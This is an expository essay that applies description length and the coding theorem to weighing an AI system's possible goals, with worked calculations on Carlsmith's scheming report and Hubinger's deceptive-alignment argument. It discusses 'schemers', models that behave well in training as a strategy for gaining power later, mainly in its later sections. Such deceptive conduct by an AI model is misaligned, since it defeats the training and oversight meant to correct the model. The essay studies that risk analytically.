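# Splitting a mind into shared capability machinery and a goal specification

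## Random programs, description length and the question of how to weigh goals

One way to describe a goal-directed mind or program is as machinery for predicting and planning, plus a specification of what the planning is for. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence have long argued that the specification can vary almost freely without making the machinery less capable. If they are right, a very large number of goals are compatible with high intelligence, which raises the question of how much weight each goal should get.

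One answer borrows from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose someone picks a program by tossing coins, and the program turns out to be good at achieving something. According to this answer, the weight of each goal it might have depends only on how many bits it takes to state that goal once the planning machinery is in place, and each further bit halves the weight. Counting the possible goals would then be the same operation as measuring the extra bits. The argument has no single author. Its mathematics dates from the 1960s and 1970s, and its picture of minds comes from later debates about AI.

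### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so an agent could be extremely intelligent and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows for some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations, and a self-modifying mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, Bostrom limits the thesis to logical possibility, so it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent agent a goal of their choosing.

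The AI theorist Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. If aliens offered to pay a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so the goal is tractable. According to the weak form, some agent in the space of possible designs therefore pursues that goal for its own sake. According to the strong form, this agent also need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. Like the paid humans, it only has to find out which actions lead to many paperclips. Some goals are not tractable (no payment would help anyone make a number of apples both even and odd). Neither form covers every architecture. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose design only lets it care about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal.

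One of Yudkowsky's supporting arguments is that the space of possible minds is very large. If it is a million bits wide, there are 2^1,000,000 chances for some mind to have a given property P, and so for the claim that no mind has P to be false. Yudkowsky grants that this argument is very generic, since P could be anything. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, repeats the point with a billion binary design choices and adds that one can still ask what most mind designs are like.

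To weigh goals, we need an answer to that last question, and we can't get one from the size of the space. Suppose half of all million-bit strings have one property and exactly one string has another. Both properties pass the existence test, but if every string is equally likely, the first has a probability of one half and the second 2^-1,000,000. The claim that some mind has a given goal is compatible with either probability, or with anything in between.

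Some critics think that writers on AI risk have slid from a claim about what is possible to a claim about what is likely. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds the basic thesis roughly correct but reads the million-bit remark as part of a counting argument, in which the size of the space is supposed to make a bad outcome likely. This reading of the remark seems too harsh, because Yudkowsky presents the thesis as a claim that at least one suitable agent exists. But Gyges also quotes a passage according to which a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would be unlikely to value anything humans value. That is a claim about probability, so it depends on a rule for how the function is drawn. The rule cannot give every goal the same probability, because there are infinitely many possible goals and equal probabilities over an infinite list cannot add up to one.

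### Programs written by coin toss

A program is a string of 0s and 1s that does something only when a machine reads it. Some machines, called universal, can imitate any other computer if the input begins with a description of that computer. In the standard textbook, *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, Li and Vitányi (2008) fix one universal machine as the reference machine. All lengths and probabilities are relative to it.

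We can produce a random program by tossing a fair coin for each input bit as the machine reads it. If the machine halts, the bits it has read by then are the program. A given n-bit program comes up with probability 2^-n.

For this to work, the machine has to detect where a program ends, so the set of programs must be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The set {0, 10, 110, 111} is prefix-free, and its members have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to one. The set {0, 01, 10} is not, because the machine would halt after the 0 and never reach the end of 01. Vitányi (2012) points out in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* that the construction depends on this restriction, because on a universal machine without it, the weights 2^-n of the halting programs add up to infinity. With the restriction, they add up to at most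 one (Kraft's inequality), and the difference from one is the probability that the machine runs forever.

The same rule can be applied to the million-bit space by choosing all million bits by coin toss and having the machine read them from the left. A particular 10-bit program begins 2^999,990 of the possible strings, or one in 1,024, because the machine halts before it reaches the other 999,990 bits, so they can be anything. A program that needs all million bits corresponds to only one string. Counting every string equally therefore already favours short programs, by a factor of exactly two per bit. *The Coding Theorem*, an expository post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the padding or dead-code argument, since the unread bits are like code that never runs.

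### Description length and the coding theorem

Many different programs can print the same string. The description length of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of ten thousand 1s. A short loop prints it, and besides the loop the program needs only the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. Strings like this are rare because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in 1,024 of the strings of any given length have a description more than 10 bits shorter than themselves, so the shortest program for a typical string is about as long as the string itself, plus or minus a little overhead.

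The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also receives y as input. If y is a long text and x is the same text backwards, K(x) may be enormous while K(x|y) is only the length of an instruction to reverse y. K(x|y) matters more for the argument about goals, because it measures how much description a thing adds to what is already there, rather than the length of its whole description. By the chain rule, the description length of two things together equals the length for the first plus the length for the second given the first, up to a small error. Neither K(x) nor K(x|y) is computable in general. One can keep finding shorter programs for a string, but usually cannot tell whether the latest is the shortest.

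Textbooks reverse the order in which the idea developed. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, wanted prior probabilities for Bayesian reasoning and assigned them to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print them. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, description length was an auxiliary concept he used to obtain these probabilities. Using description length to weigh hypotheses before seeing any evidence is therefore close to its original purpose.

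Write P(x) for the probability that a random program prints x. It is a sum with one term for every program p that prints x:

P(x) = sum of 2^(-length of p)

Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that this sum is never far from its largest term. There is a constant C, the same for every x, such that

2^(-K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ C × 2^(-K(x))

*Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) illustrates this result, the coding theorem, with a string of one hundred 1s. A hundred coin tosses produce that string with probability 2^-100, or about 10^-30, the same as any other string of that length. If the tosses instead supply the bits of a program, and the shortest program for a hundred 1s takes 30 bits (a figure chosen for the example), the string comes up with a probability of at least one in about a billion. A patternless string of the same length is no more likely than before.

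The left-hand inequality is immediate, since the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. The right-hand one is more surprising, because it limits how far a string with no short program can make up for it by having many long ones. Suppose string A has one program of 10 bits and string B has a thousand programs of 30 bits each. A gets 1/1,024, or roughly 0.001, and B gets a thousand times 2^-30, which is a little less than one in a million. A's weight is about a thousand times B's, and B would need 1,048,576 programs of 30 bits to match it.

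Suppose, though, that B did have that many. Levin's theorem implies that B would then have a short program as well. *The Coding Theorem* gives the construction:

1. Run all programs side by side, a step at a time, and keep a running total of the probability that each output has collected so far.
2. Whenever the total for some output first passes a threshold 2^-n, give that output a new codeword of about n bits.
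3. To decode a codeword, repeat the whole procedure and see which output receives it.

Because the probabilities of all outputs sum to at most one, another codeword of the required length that is not the beginning of an earlier one is always available. The decoder is a single fixed program, so its length adds the same number of bits to every string's description. In our example, B's million programs have a joint weight of 2^-10, so B has a description of about 10 bits plus that fixed overhead. The procedure would take extremely long to run, but description length does not include running time.

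The overhead is the source of the constant C. In Vitányi's proof, the new codewords are at most three bits longer than the ideal length, but describing the decoder to the reference machine takes additional bits. If C is larger than 16, the theorem alone is not enough to determine whether a string with a 10-bit description is more probable than one with a 14-bit description. The theorem is more useful when the description lengths differ by a larger amount. This uncertainty does not arise when comparing two particular programs, since a 10-bit program is exactly 16 times as probable as a 14-bit program.

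Vitányi also proves a conditional version. If y is on the machine's auxiliary tape before the tossing starts, the probability that the random program prints x is 2^(-K(x|y)), again up to a constant factor. Vitányi shows that the theorem no longer holds up to a constant factor under ordinary conditioning, which means drawing x and y together and keeping only the cases with the right y.

### How much depends on the machine

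K(x) depends on the programming language, because some tasks are short in one language and long in another, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Grünwald and Vitányi explain why in terms of compilers. If we put a Java-to-LISP compiler, written in LISP, in front of the shortest Java program that prints x, we get a LISP program that prints x. It is longer than the Java program by the length of the compiler, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two description lengths can never differ by more than a fixed number of bits.

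The fixed constant can be large. If a change of machine shifts a length by 20 bits, the corresponding probability changes by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Compilers between working programming languages are much longer than 20 bits. The theory was built for strings of ever greater length, where a constant shift eventually stops mattering. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that stating an exact value of K for one particular object is not very meaningful.

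A shift in description length cancels in comparisons if it is the same for every candidate, but it need not be the same. Suppose the shortest descriptions of two goals are 10 and 14 bits long on some reference machine, and consider a new machine that reads the first bit of its input. If that bit is 0, the new machine prints the second goal and halts. If it is 1, the new machine runs the remaining bits as the old machine would. The new machine is universal and satisfies the invariance theorem, but the first goal now takes 11 bits and the second takes one. In a comparison by shortest programs, the odds change from 16 to 1 in favour of the first goal to 1,024 to 1 against it.

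This machine seems rigged, with the bits of the second goal hidden in its wiring. But saying so requires an independent way to tell a rigged machine from a fair one, and the invariance theorem does not provide one. The choice of machine works as a prior opinion about which goals are simple. People who agree on a family of reasonable machines, none of which has a short code for any special goal, can agree on large differences in weight, but a difference of four bits is much more likely to change from one machine to another.

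Some universal machines do not satisfy the theorem. Li and Vitányi describe one that accepts a program only if it appears twice in a row. It can compute everything other machines can, but every description is at least twice as long as it has to be, and a four-bit gap between two programs becomes eight bits. The theorem applies only to "additively optimal" machines, meaning that no other machine's descriptions are shorter by more than a fixed number of bits, so the reference machine has to be one of these.

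### Optimizers, cores and goals

So far, x has been a string that a program prints before it halts, but an agent is a program that acts. To apply the theory to agents, x can be the text of the agent's program or a finite record of what the agent does in some test. The word "intelligent" is too vague to pick out a set of programs, so the argument uses "competent optimizer" to mean a program that reliably brings about outcomes that score high on some goal, by a stated test. This definition is close to Yudkowsky's description of an agent that steers outcomes towards high scores on an outcome-scoring function, and leaves open which function that is.

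The argument then assumes that such programs can be split into a capability core and a goal specification. The capability core is the machinery for modelling the world and planning that competent programs are supposed to share. The goal specification determines which outcomes the core is used to bring about. Its extra bits are the bits it adds to a program that already contains the core. In the notation above, the smallest possible number of extra bits is K(g|c), where g is the goal specification and c is the core. Read as a claim about code length, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis would mean that a competent program is about as long as its core and its extra bits together.

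Suppose the core takes 1,000,000 bits on the reference machine and two goals take 10 and 14 bits to specify, so the complete programs have 1,000,010 and 1,000,014 bits. Real goals may well be longer, and Bostrom thinks that an AI with a simple aim, such as making paperclips, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Coin tosses would produce the first program with probability 2^-1,000,010 and the second with probability 2^-1,000,014, so nobody could expect to see either one. Nearly all of that improbability comes from the million bits of core that the two programs share.

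## What conditioning on competence does to the weights

Coin tosses almost never produce a competent optimizer. In the example with a million-bit core and goals of 10 and 14 bits, the likelier of the two programs comes up about once in 10^301,033 draws. The argument about goals starts after a program has been drawn and found competent. Conditioning on competence means discarding every program that fails the competence test and scaling up the remaining weights until they add up to one. The scaling multiplies them all by the same number, so if one surviving program was 16 times as probable as another before the test, it still is afterwards.

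Levin (2014), in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, describes inductive guessing in general as restricting a prior distribution to the set of possibilities that fit the observations. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, works through a case close to the one about goals, aiming to show that a good controller has to carry information about the system it controls. The random program in that case encodes a world and a regulator, and the evidence is the string they print when they interact. The same steps apply to a core and a goal if we replace "prints this string" with "passes the competence test".

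### From random programs to goals

The coding theorem is about programs that print something and halt, so let the random program print the text of an agent. A fixed wrapper program then runs that text in the competence test.

1. Give every program p the weight 2^(-length of p). The weight of an agent text x is P(x), the sum of the weights of all programs that print it.
2. Keep only the agents that pass the test, and call their total weight Z. An agent that passes now has probability P(x)/Z, and one that fails has probability zero.
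3. Assume that every agent that passes is a pair, a core c and a goal specification g, which the wrapper puts together. Its probability is P(c,g)/Z.
4. By the coding theorem, P(c,g) equals 2^(-K(c,g)) up to a constant factor, where K(c,g) is the length of the shortest program that prints both parts.
5. By the chain rule, K(c,g) = K(c) + K(g|c*), up to a constant number of bits. Here c* is the shortest program that prints c.
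6. The probability of the pair is therefore about 2^(-K(c)) × 2^(-K(g|c*)) / Z. If two goals g1 and g2 go with the same core, both probabilities contain the same 2^(-K(c)) and the same Z. These cancel when we divide one by the other:

P(c,g1) / P(c,g2) ≈ 2^(K(g2|c*) - K(g1|c*))

With the core held fixed, the weight of a goal is proportional to 2^(-K(g|c*)). In the example, the weights of the two complete programs share the factor 2^-1,000,000. Dividing it out leaves 2^-10 and 2^-14, a ratio of 16 to 1. If these were the only two goals a competent program could have, the first would have a probability of 16/17, or about 94%, and the second about 6%. A core of a thousand or a billion bits would give the same percentages.

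The derivation depends on how the test treats different goals. Both pairs pass a test of whether the agent achieves its own goal, whatever that is, so the test does not change their ratio. If the test were noisy and the second agent passed only half the time, the odds would rise to 32 to 1. A test of performance on one particular task would also remove every goal that does not lead the agent to do that task. The formula then gives the relative weights of the remaining goals.

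### Why the goal costs only its extra bits

Because of step 5, the result contains K(g|c*) rather than K(g). Suppose the first goal takes 5,000 bits to describe from scratch, because it concerns some complicated thing in the world. The core needs a detailed model of the world anyway. If that model already includes the thing, 10 more bits may be enough to single it out, and the goal's weight would then be 2^-10 rather than 2^-5,000. Ruffini calls the other 4,990 bits mutual algorithmic information, which is the number of bits saved by describing two things together. A goal that is complicated in isolation can therefore have a large weight if the core already contains most of the complication.

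The first half of the chain rule says that K(c,g) cannot be much more than the sum, because a program can print both parts by starting with c* and continuing with the shortest instructions for getting from c* to g. The second half, that K(c,g) cannot be much less than the sum, is less obvious. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) contains a counting proof of the second half for plain complexity, a version of description length that does not require programs to be prefix-free.

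Suppose some program of 1,000,010 bits prints our pair (c, g). There are fewer than 2^1,000,011 programs of that length or shorter, so they print fewer than 2^1,000,011 pairs. Suppose between 513 and 1,024 of those pairs have c as their first member. Then 10 bits are enough to pick out g from c's partners. Because the total number of pairs is limited, fewer than 2^1,000,002 cores can have more than 512 partners each, so about 1,000,002 bits are enough to pick out c. The two numbers add up to 1,000,012, only two more than the length of the joint description.

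But a program needs the number 1,000,010 to generate these lists, and stating a number of that size takes 20 bits or more, which causes the logarithmic error in the plain version. According to *Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, the version with prefix-free programs and c* holds up to a constant, but its proof is difficult.

### More than one core

Competent programs may not all have the same core. If several cores will do, the weight of a goal is a sum over them:

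weight of g ∝ sum over cores c of 2^(-K(c)) × 2^(-K(g|c*))

Dividing by the sum of the factors 2^(-K(c)) turns this into a weighted average of the goal's weights under the different cores, in which shorter cores count for more. (If a core cannot serve some goal at all, its term for that goal is zero.)

Suppose there is a second core of 1,000,003 bits, three more than the first. It represents the world differently, so specifying the first goal takes 12 extra bits and specifying the second takes 8. The complete programs for the first goal have 1,000,010 and 1,000,015 bits, and those for the second goal have 1,000,014 and 1,000,011. In units of 2^-1,000,015, the first goal has a weight of 32 + 1 = 33 and the second has 2 + 16 = 18. The odds in favor of the first goal drop from 16 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, although the second core has only an eighth of the first one's weight. If the second core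 were 20 bits longer than the first, the odds would be 16 to 1 again, to within a hundredth of a percent.

When cores compete, a core's length matters only relative to the lengths of the others. A single core that is dozens of bits longer than the shortest can usually be ignored. But a great many longer cores might matter together, since 2^30 cores that are each 10 bits longer than the shortest would outweigh it by a factor of about a million.

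Levin raises the same worry about Occam's razor, that the complicated members of a set might together outweigh the simple ones. He proves that the combined weight of a finite set is close to the weight of its simplest member, except in exotic sets that contain a lot of information about the halting problem, the problem of telling which programs eventually stop. A set that a short program can list cannot contain much information of any kind, so if the competence test is computable and short to state, many longer cores with that much combined weight would imply that a much shorter core exists too. This holds only up to logarithmic terms, which come to a few dozen bits for cores of this size.

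### Fifty bits in a trillion-parameter model

The odds between two goals with the same core depend only on the difference in their number of extra bits. In the running example, a difference of four bits is 0.0004% of the program, but it makes one goal 16 times as probable as the other.

The philosopher Carlsmith makes a comparison of this kind in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report about whether AI systems might become "schemers", which behave well in training as a strategy for getting power later. Very many goals could motivate scheming, so a training process that favors simple goals has more goals to choose from if it produces a schemer. Carlsmith asks how much simpler a schemer's goal could be as a result.

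The first estimate is of how many parameters it takes to represent a concept. If at most 1% of a trillion-parameter model goes to concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 of them, then each takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. Carlsmith therefore argues that the relevant quantity is the additional complexity of pursuing a concept the model already has. This is the informal counterpart of K(g|c*), measured in parameters.

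To estimate how many more parameters a non-schemer's goal needs than a schemer's, Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, any of which could become its goal. Each concept could have its own 50-bit label, so an efficient scheme for pointing at concepts needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the simplest non-schemer goal needs a pointer of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then a schemer saves at most 50 parameters. Carlsmith notes that this is one twenty-billionth of the capacity of a trillion-parameter model and concludes that the advantage is probably very small.

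Under random sampling, the same 50 bits make one goal 2^50 (about a quadrillion) times as probable as another. Even much smaller differences would matter. In one of Carlsmith's illustrations, the concept of pleasure is number 15 in an internal database and the Japanese aesthetic concept of wabi-sabi is number 125,355, so wabi-sabi takes "a few more bits" to look up. In binary, the two numbers have 4 and 17 digits, and the 13 extra bits would make pleasure 8,192 times as probable a goal.

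Both calculations are correct, but they assume different reasons for training to produce simple goals. In the explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling, a simpler algorithm frees parameters that the model can use to get more reward. The saving should then be compared with the model's total capacity, and 50 spare parameters in a trillion would hardly improve its performance. In the other explanation, training resembles drawing models at random and keeping one that performs well. Simple goals are then more common among the models that pass, even though they don't improve performance, and each bit of simplicity makes a goal twice as common, however large the model is. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but does not assume that a model's probability is proportional to its simplicity in this sense.

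A training process might also penalize each extra bit by a factor between one and two. If the factor is 1.01, 50 extra bits change the odds by a factor of about 1.6, and if it is 1.5, by a factor of more than 600 million. So we need to know the penalty per bit to convert a number of bits into a probability. The derivation above gives that penalty for random programs, but for any other process, someone has to measure it or argue for it.

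In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) reasons about trained networks in a way much closer to the random-sampling story. Hubinger divides a model into a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective. Every model that does well needs essentially the same first two parts, so these models differ in complexity mainly because of their objectives. This is the cancellation of the core, stated without the coding theorem. Hubinger thinks that training favours deceptive models (roughly what Carlsmith calls schemers) but does not know by how much. Hubinger says that we are "some number of bits underwater" and that the number matters a lot, because a modest technique such as combining several models might be enough for 10 bits, while 10,000 might require a fundamental change to the training process.

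If non-deceptive models are at a 10-bit disadvantage, the odds against getting one by random sampling are about 1,000 to 1. Someone who could train a few thousand models and recognize the non-deceptive ones would probably find one. At 10,000 bits the odds are about 10^3,010 to 1, and no feasible number of training runs would be enough. On the capacity story, by contrast, even 10,000 bits are only a hundred-millionth of a trillion-parameter model. Hubinger assumes that deceptive and non-deceptive models behave identically in training, so recognizing the non-deceptive ones would be hard in either case and would require evidence other than their training behaviour.

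### How exact the result is

The ratio of 16 to 1 is exact for two particular programs, but only approximate once we add up all the ways of writing each pair. The constants in steps 4 and 5 don't cancel along with the core, because they are bounds on the error, and the error itself can differ from goal to goal. If the two steps together can misstate the difference between two goals by up to 10 bits, then when the computed ratio is 16 to 1, the true ratio could be anywhere from 16,384 to 1 in favour of the first goal to 64 to 1 against it. A computed difference of 50 bits would still leave odds of at least 2^40 to 1.

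Writing K(g|c) instead of K(g|c*) introduces another error. K(g|c) is easier to interpret, since it measures what the goal adds to the core itself, but c* contains slightly more information than c. Running c* produces c, and counting the bits of c* gives K(c), which in general cannot be computed from c alone. Vitányi shows that ordinary conditioning, which the derivation uses, leads to the description length given both c and K(c), which amounts to K(g|c*). According to *Algorithmic Statistics*, replacing c* with c introduces unavoidable logarithmic errors.

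For a core of about a million bits, K(c) is a number with 20 binary digits, so the error could be 20 bits or a little more. That is a factor of a million, far more than the 16 in the example. But such an error should rarely come up for goals that anyone would care about, because K(g|c) and K(g|c*) differ only to the extent that the goal specification contains information about the number K(c). The goal of keeping a counter at exactly K(c) contains such information, but the goal of making paperclips presumably doesn't, so the simpler expression is good enough for it.

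### Agents that never halt

So far the random program has printed the text of an agent and halted. It would be more natural to let the random program be the agent and compare behaviours instead of texts. But an agent may go on acting indefinitely, and the coding theorem relies on halting, because a program's output isn't final until it halts.

*Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov, 2023) studies programs that may run forever and list the members of a set of numbers. An older result guarantees that if a random program has any chance of listing a set, some particular program lists it. The question is how short that program can be. For halting programs, its length is the negative logarithm of the probability, up to a small error. For programs that need not halt, Solovay proved in the 1970s that the length is at most about three times that logarithm. The paper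 lowers this factor to two, a bound already known for finite sets. The best possible factor is between one and two, and finding it reduces to solving a combinatorial game.

An error that multiplies the length is much worse for the argument about goals than one that adds a constant to it. Suppose the shortest programs for two such behaviours have 1,000,010 and 1,000,014 bits. These bounds allow the negative logarithm of each probability to be anything from about 500,000 to a little over 1,000,000, so the four-bit difference cannot be used to infer which behaviour is more probable. Nobody has shown that discrepancies this large occur, and they do not if the best factor is one. But that has not been proved either, so there is no proof that the core cancels in this setting.

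The situation is better if we model the agent as a program that emits one action after another and ask how likely the sequence is to begin in a certain way. Researchers once conjectured that this probability, too, matches description length up to a constant. Gács disproved this in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983) by analysing a game in which one player requests memory in instalments and the other has to allocate it permanently. Each item must get some of its memory in one piece, so that it has a short address. A short program is like one of these pieces, an unbroken block of coin-toss sequences that all lead to the same behaviour. A behaviour can have a high probability without a block of that size if its probability is spread over many small fragments.

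The discrepancy is modest here. Gács's original lower bound on it grows so slowly with the length of the sequence that it is practically constant. Day's *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (2009) raises the bound to roughly the logarithm of the logarithm of the length, which is about 4 for a million binary actions. Such gaps occur for infinitely many sequences, but the results do not show that they are typical. Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) give an upper bound: the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence and halts exceeds the negative logarithm of the probability by at most the number of bits needed to state the sequence's length, plus a constant. For a million actions, that is a few dozen bits at most. Hutter's *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* shows that the chain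 rule also holds only up to a logarithmic error for programs whose output may continue past the given sequence. Together, these errors could cancel a difference of four bits between two goals, but not one of several hundred.

Ruffini avoids these problems by fixing the number of steps in advance and giving that number to every program as an input that doesn't count toward the program's length. The record of those steps is a finite string, so the ordinary coding theorem applies to it. But two goals that lead to the same actions up to the last step produce the same record, however much the actions differ afterwards. Hubinger's deceptive and non-deceptive models would have the same record if it stopped at the end of training. Comparing the texts of the agents, as in the derivation, distinguishes these models, but it also distinguishes agents that are written differently and would behave identically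 forever.

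## Why counting goals and measuring extra bits agree

According to the derivation, a goal's weight depends on how many bits it adds to the core. Debates about the goals of AI systems more often involve counting. A common argument is that very many goals would give a capable system a reason to deceive its makers and only a few would not, so a deceptive system seems more likely. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that this reasoning is unsound and that almost all arguments for taking such deception seriously depend on it. Their essay started a long discussion among AI safety researchers, much of it about what to count. For random programs, counting the possible program texts gives the same result as measuring bits, but counting goals or behaviours can give a very different one.

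### Counting endings

With the million-bit core of the running example fixed, the next 20 bits can form 2^20 = 1,048,576 endings, all equally likely if coin tosses choose the bits. The code for the first goal fills 10 of the 20 bits. The machine never reads the other 10, so 2^10 = 1,024 endings give the program that goal. The code for the second goal fills 14 bits and leaves six free, so 2^6 = 64 endings give the program that goal. If we count each ending once, the odds are 1,024 to 64, or 16 to 1, the same as we got from the four-bit difference.

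This is the padding argument applied to the goal alone, so any number that leaves room for the longer code would work as well as 20. If we counted goals instead of endings, each goal would count once and the odds would be even.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes puts the equivalence into words in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Someone counting goals notices that there are many more strings like "The goal is aardvark" and "The goal is abacus" than the single string "The goal is helpfulness", and someone who cares about simplicity notices that "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". Byrnes imagines that a program containing only the shorter string takes whatever random bits come next in memory as its goal.

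Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 words, each with a 17-bit number. Leaving the sentence unfinished then saves 17 bits, which makes the unfinished sentence 2^17 times as probable as the sentence about helpfulness. That factor, 131,072, equals the number of words in the dictionary.

### The weight of a class of goals

Now suppose there are 1,000 goals with 14-bit codes. Each has 64 endings, so together they have 64,000, which is 62.5 times as many as the 10-bit goal has. Each one is still 16 times less probable than the 10-bit goal. But the probability that the program's goal is one of the thousand is about the same as for a single goal with a 4-bit code, which would have 65,536 endings.

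In general, the class weight of N goals of length L is

N × 2^(-L) = 2^(-(L - log2 N))

so the class acts like one goal of length L - log2 N. For the thousand goals, log2 N is about 9.97, and the class costs about 4.03 bits. If the codes differ in length, we have to add up the weights one by one. Because no code is the beginning of another, there can never be more than 2^L goals of length L, so a class never costs less than zero bits.

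Each extra bit halves a goal's weight, so longer goals match the total weight of shorter ones only if their number doubles with each bit. Suppose a class contains one goal of 11 bits, one of 12, one of 13 and so on without end. Its total weight is 2^-11 + 2^-12 + 2^-13 + ... = 2^-10. This is exactly the weight of a single 10-bit goal, so an infinite class isn't necessarily likely.

One reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting adds if simplicity already determines the weights. We can count losing lottery tickets because every ticket has the same chance. But if a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6, even though nearly all possible guesses are wrong. The reply was to multiply the number of cases by their relative probability. In the example with a thousand goals, ignoring the number of goals would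 make them look 1,000 times less probable together than they are. Ignoring their length would give them odds of 1,000 to 1 over the 10-bit goal, which is 16 times too high.

In the talk on deceptive alignment, Hubinger uses a shortcut that estimates the size of a class from the complexity of its simplest member. For the thousand goals, this gives 14 bits instead of 4, so it underestimates the class's size by a factor of 1,000. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* thought the shortcut was probably wrong. Another replied that it matches a well-known approximation in algorithmic information theory, but that the approximation may be too rough for real neural networks.

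Levin's result about finite sets partly supports the shortcut. If a short program can list the members of a class, the simplest member can't need hundreds of bits more than the class as a whole. But the error terms are large enough that the result can't rule out a gap of 10 bits.

### Any long-term goal will do

In the talk, Hubinger compares three classes of model that all do well in training, and names them after religious figures. A "Christ" wants what humans want because its own structure makes it so, a "Luther" looks up what humans want in something like a Bible, and a "Pascal" cares about something else and behaves well for fear of punishment. According to Hubinger, there is essentially one Christ, but there are several Luthers because they can point to the Bible in different ways, and a huge number of Pascals because a Pascal can have any long-term goal.

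Hubinger gave a more mathematical version of the argument in a 2024 comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Suppose a model consists of a world model of *n* bits, a search procedure of *m* bits and an objective. The aligned objective takes *a* bits. A deceptive model's objective takes *l* bits to specify that it is long-term and *b* more to specify which long-term objective it is.

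Let a be 12, l be 8 and b be 10. The aligned model then takes n + m + 12 bits. A particular deceptive model takes n + m + 18 bits, so it is 64 times less probable than the aligned one. But there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to fill in the last 10 bits. If each of them gives a long-term objective, the deceptive models have a combined weight of

2^10 × 2^(-(n + m + 18)) = 2^(-(n + m + 8))

which is 16 times the weight of the aligned model. The value of b has dropped out. A longer completion makes each deceptive model less probable but adds more of them at the same rate, so the comparison depends only on whether l is smaller than a. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, found the step that introduces b confusing and posted a reworded version, which Hubinger endorsed as equivalent.

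The cancellation works only if nearly every ending completes a valid long-term goal. If half of the endings are gibberish, the class takes one more bit to specify and the odds fall to 8 to 1. If only 64 of the 1,024 endings are valid, the class takes 12 bits and the odds are even. This condition is easy to overlook in Byrnes's example because the words are numbered, so every 17-bit string names something. If the program had to spell its goal letter by letter, most random endings would not be words, and we would also have to know what the program does with a goal like "xqvjw". A planner given such a goal might do nothing useful and fail the competence test.

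Greenblatt also pointed out that the argument allows only one objective that is not deceptive and still does well enough in training. A world model may well represent many things that are almost perfectly correlated with reward, and a model could pursue any of them. If 16 such objectives take 12 bits each, together they have the same weight as a single 8-bit objective, and the deceptive class loses its advantage. Strictly speaking, most of these 16 would not be aligned, because they would differ from what humans want in some situations. But Greenblatt thinks they might be safe enough in practice, for example if the model cares only about the near future.

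Hubinger agreed with this and said that the model was the simplest possible formalization. Its main purpose was to show that a counting argument can be both sound and consistent with what is known about how neural networks generalize. Elsewhere in the discussion, Hubinger said he did not have an airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely.

Another comment in the same discussion gives a reason to expect the long-term class to be larger. An AI system that learns by reinforcement has to make many predictions about the distant future, at least as intermediate steps, but it needs to compute something that tracks its reward almost perfectly only once. If its goal were a random weighted combination of everything it predicts, it would be much more likely to depend mostly on long-run outcomes than to match the reward. This may not be the right measure, according to the comment. It uses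 the amount of variation in the network's internal activity instead of code lengths, and the two may not agree. Nobody has estimated a and l for a real system, but the argument shows what someone would have to find out to do so.

### The argument that networks must overfit

A neural network overfits if it gives the right answers on its training data but learns nothing that carries over to new data. Belrose and Pope try to discredit the counting argument about deception by constructing a parallel argument about overfitting. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on unseen data. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect training to produce one.

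Belrose and Pope use the example of a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100,000,000 possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, functions that assign a sum to every pair. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions answer all of them correctly. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Using logarithms, it is roughly one in 10^185,000,000. If all functions that fit the training data were equally likely, the network almost certainly would not have generalized, but it did.

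Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent the bad functions. They cite experiments by Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data and obtained ones with nearly perfect training accuracy and test accuracy no better than chance. Belrose and Pope also say that wider networks usually generalize better, whereas the counting argument predicts that larger networks generalize worse because they can represent more functions.

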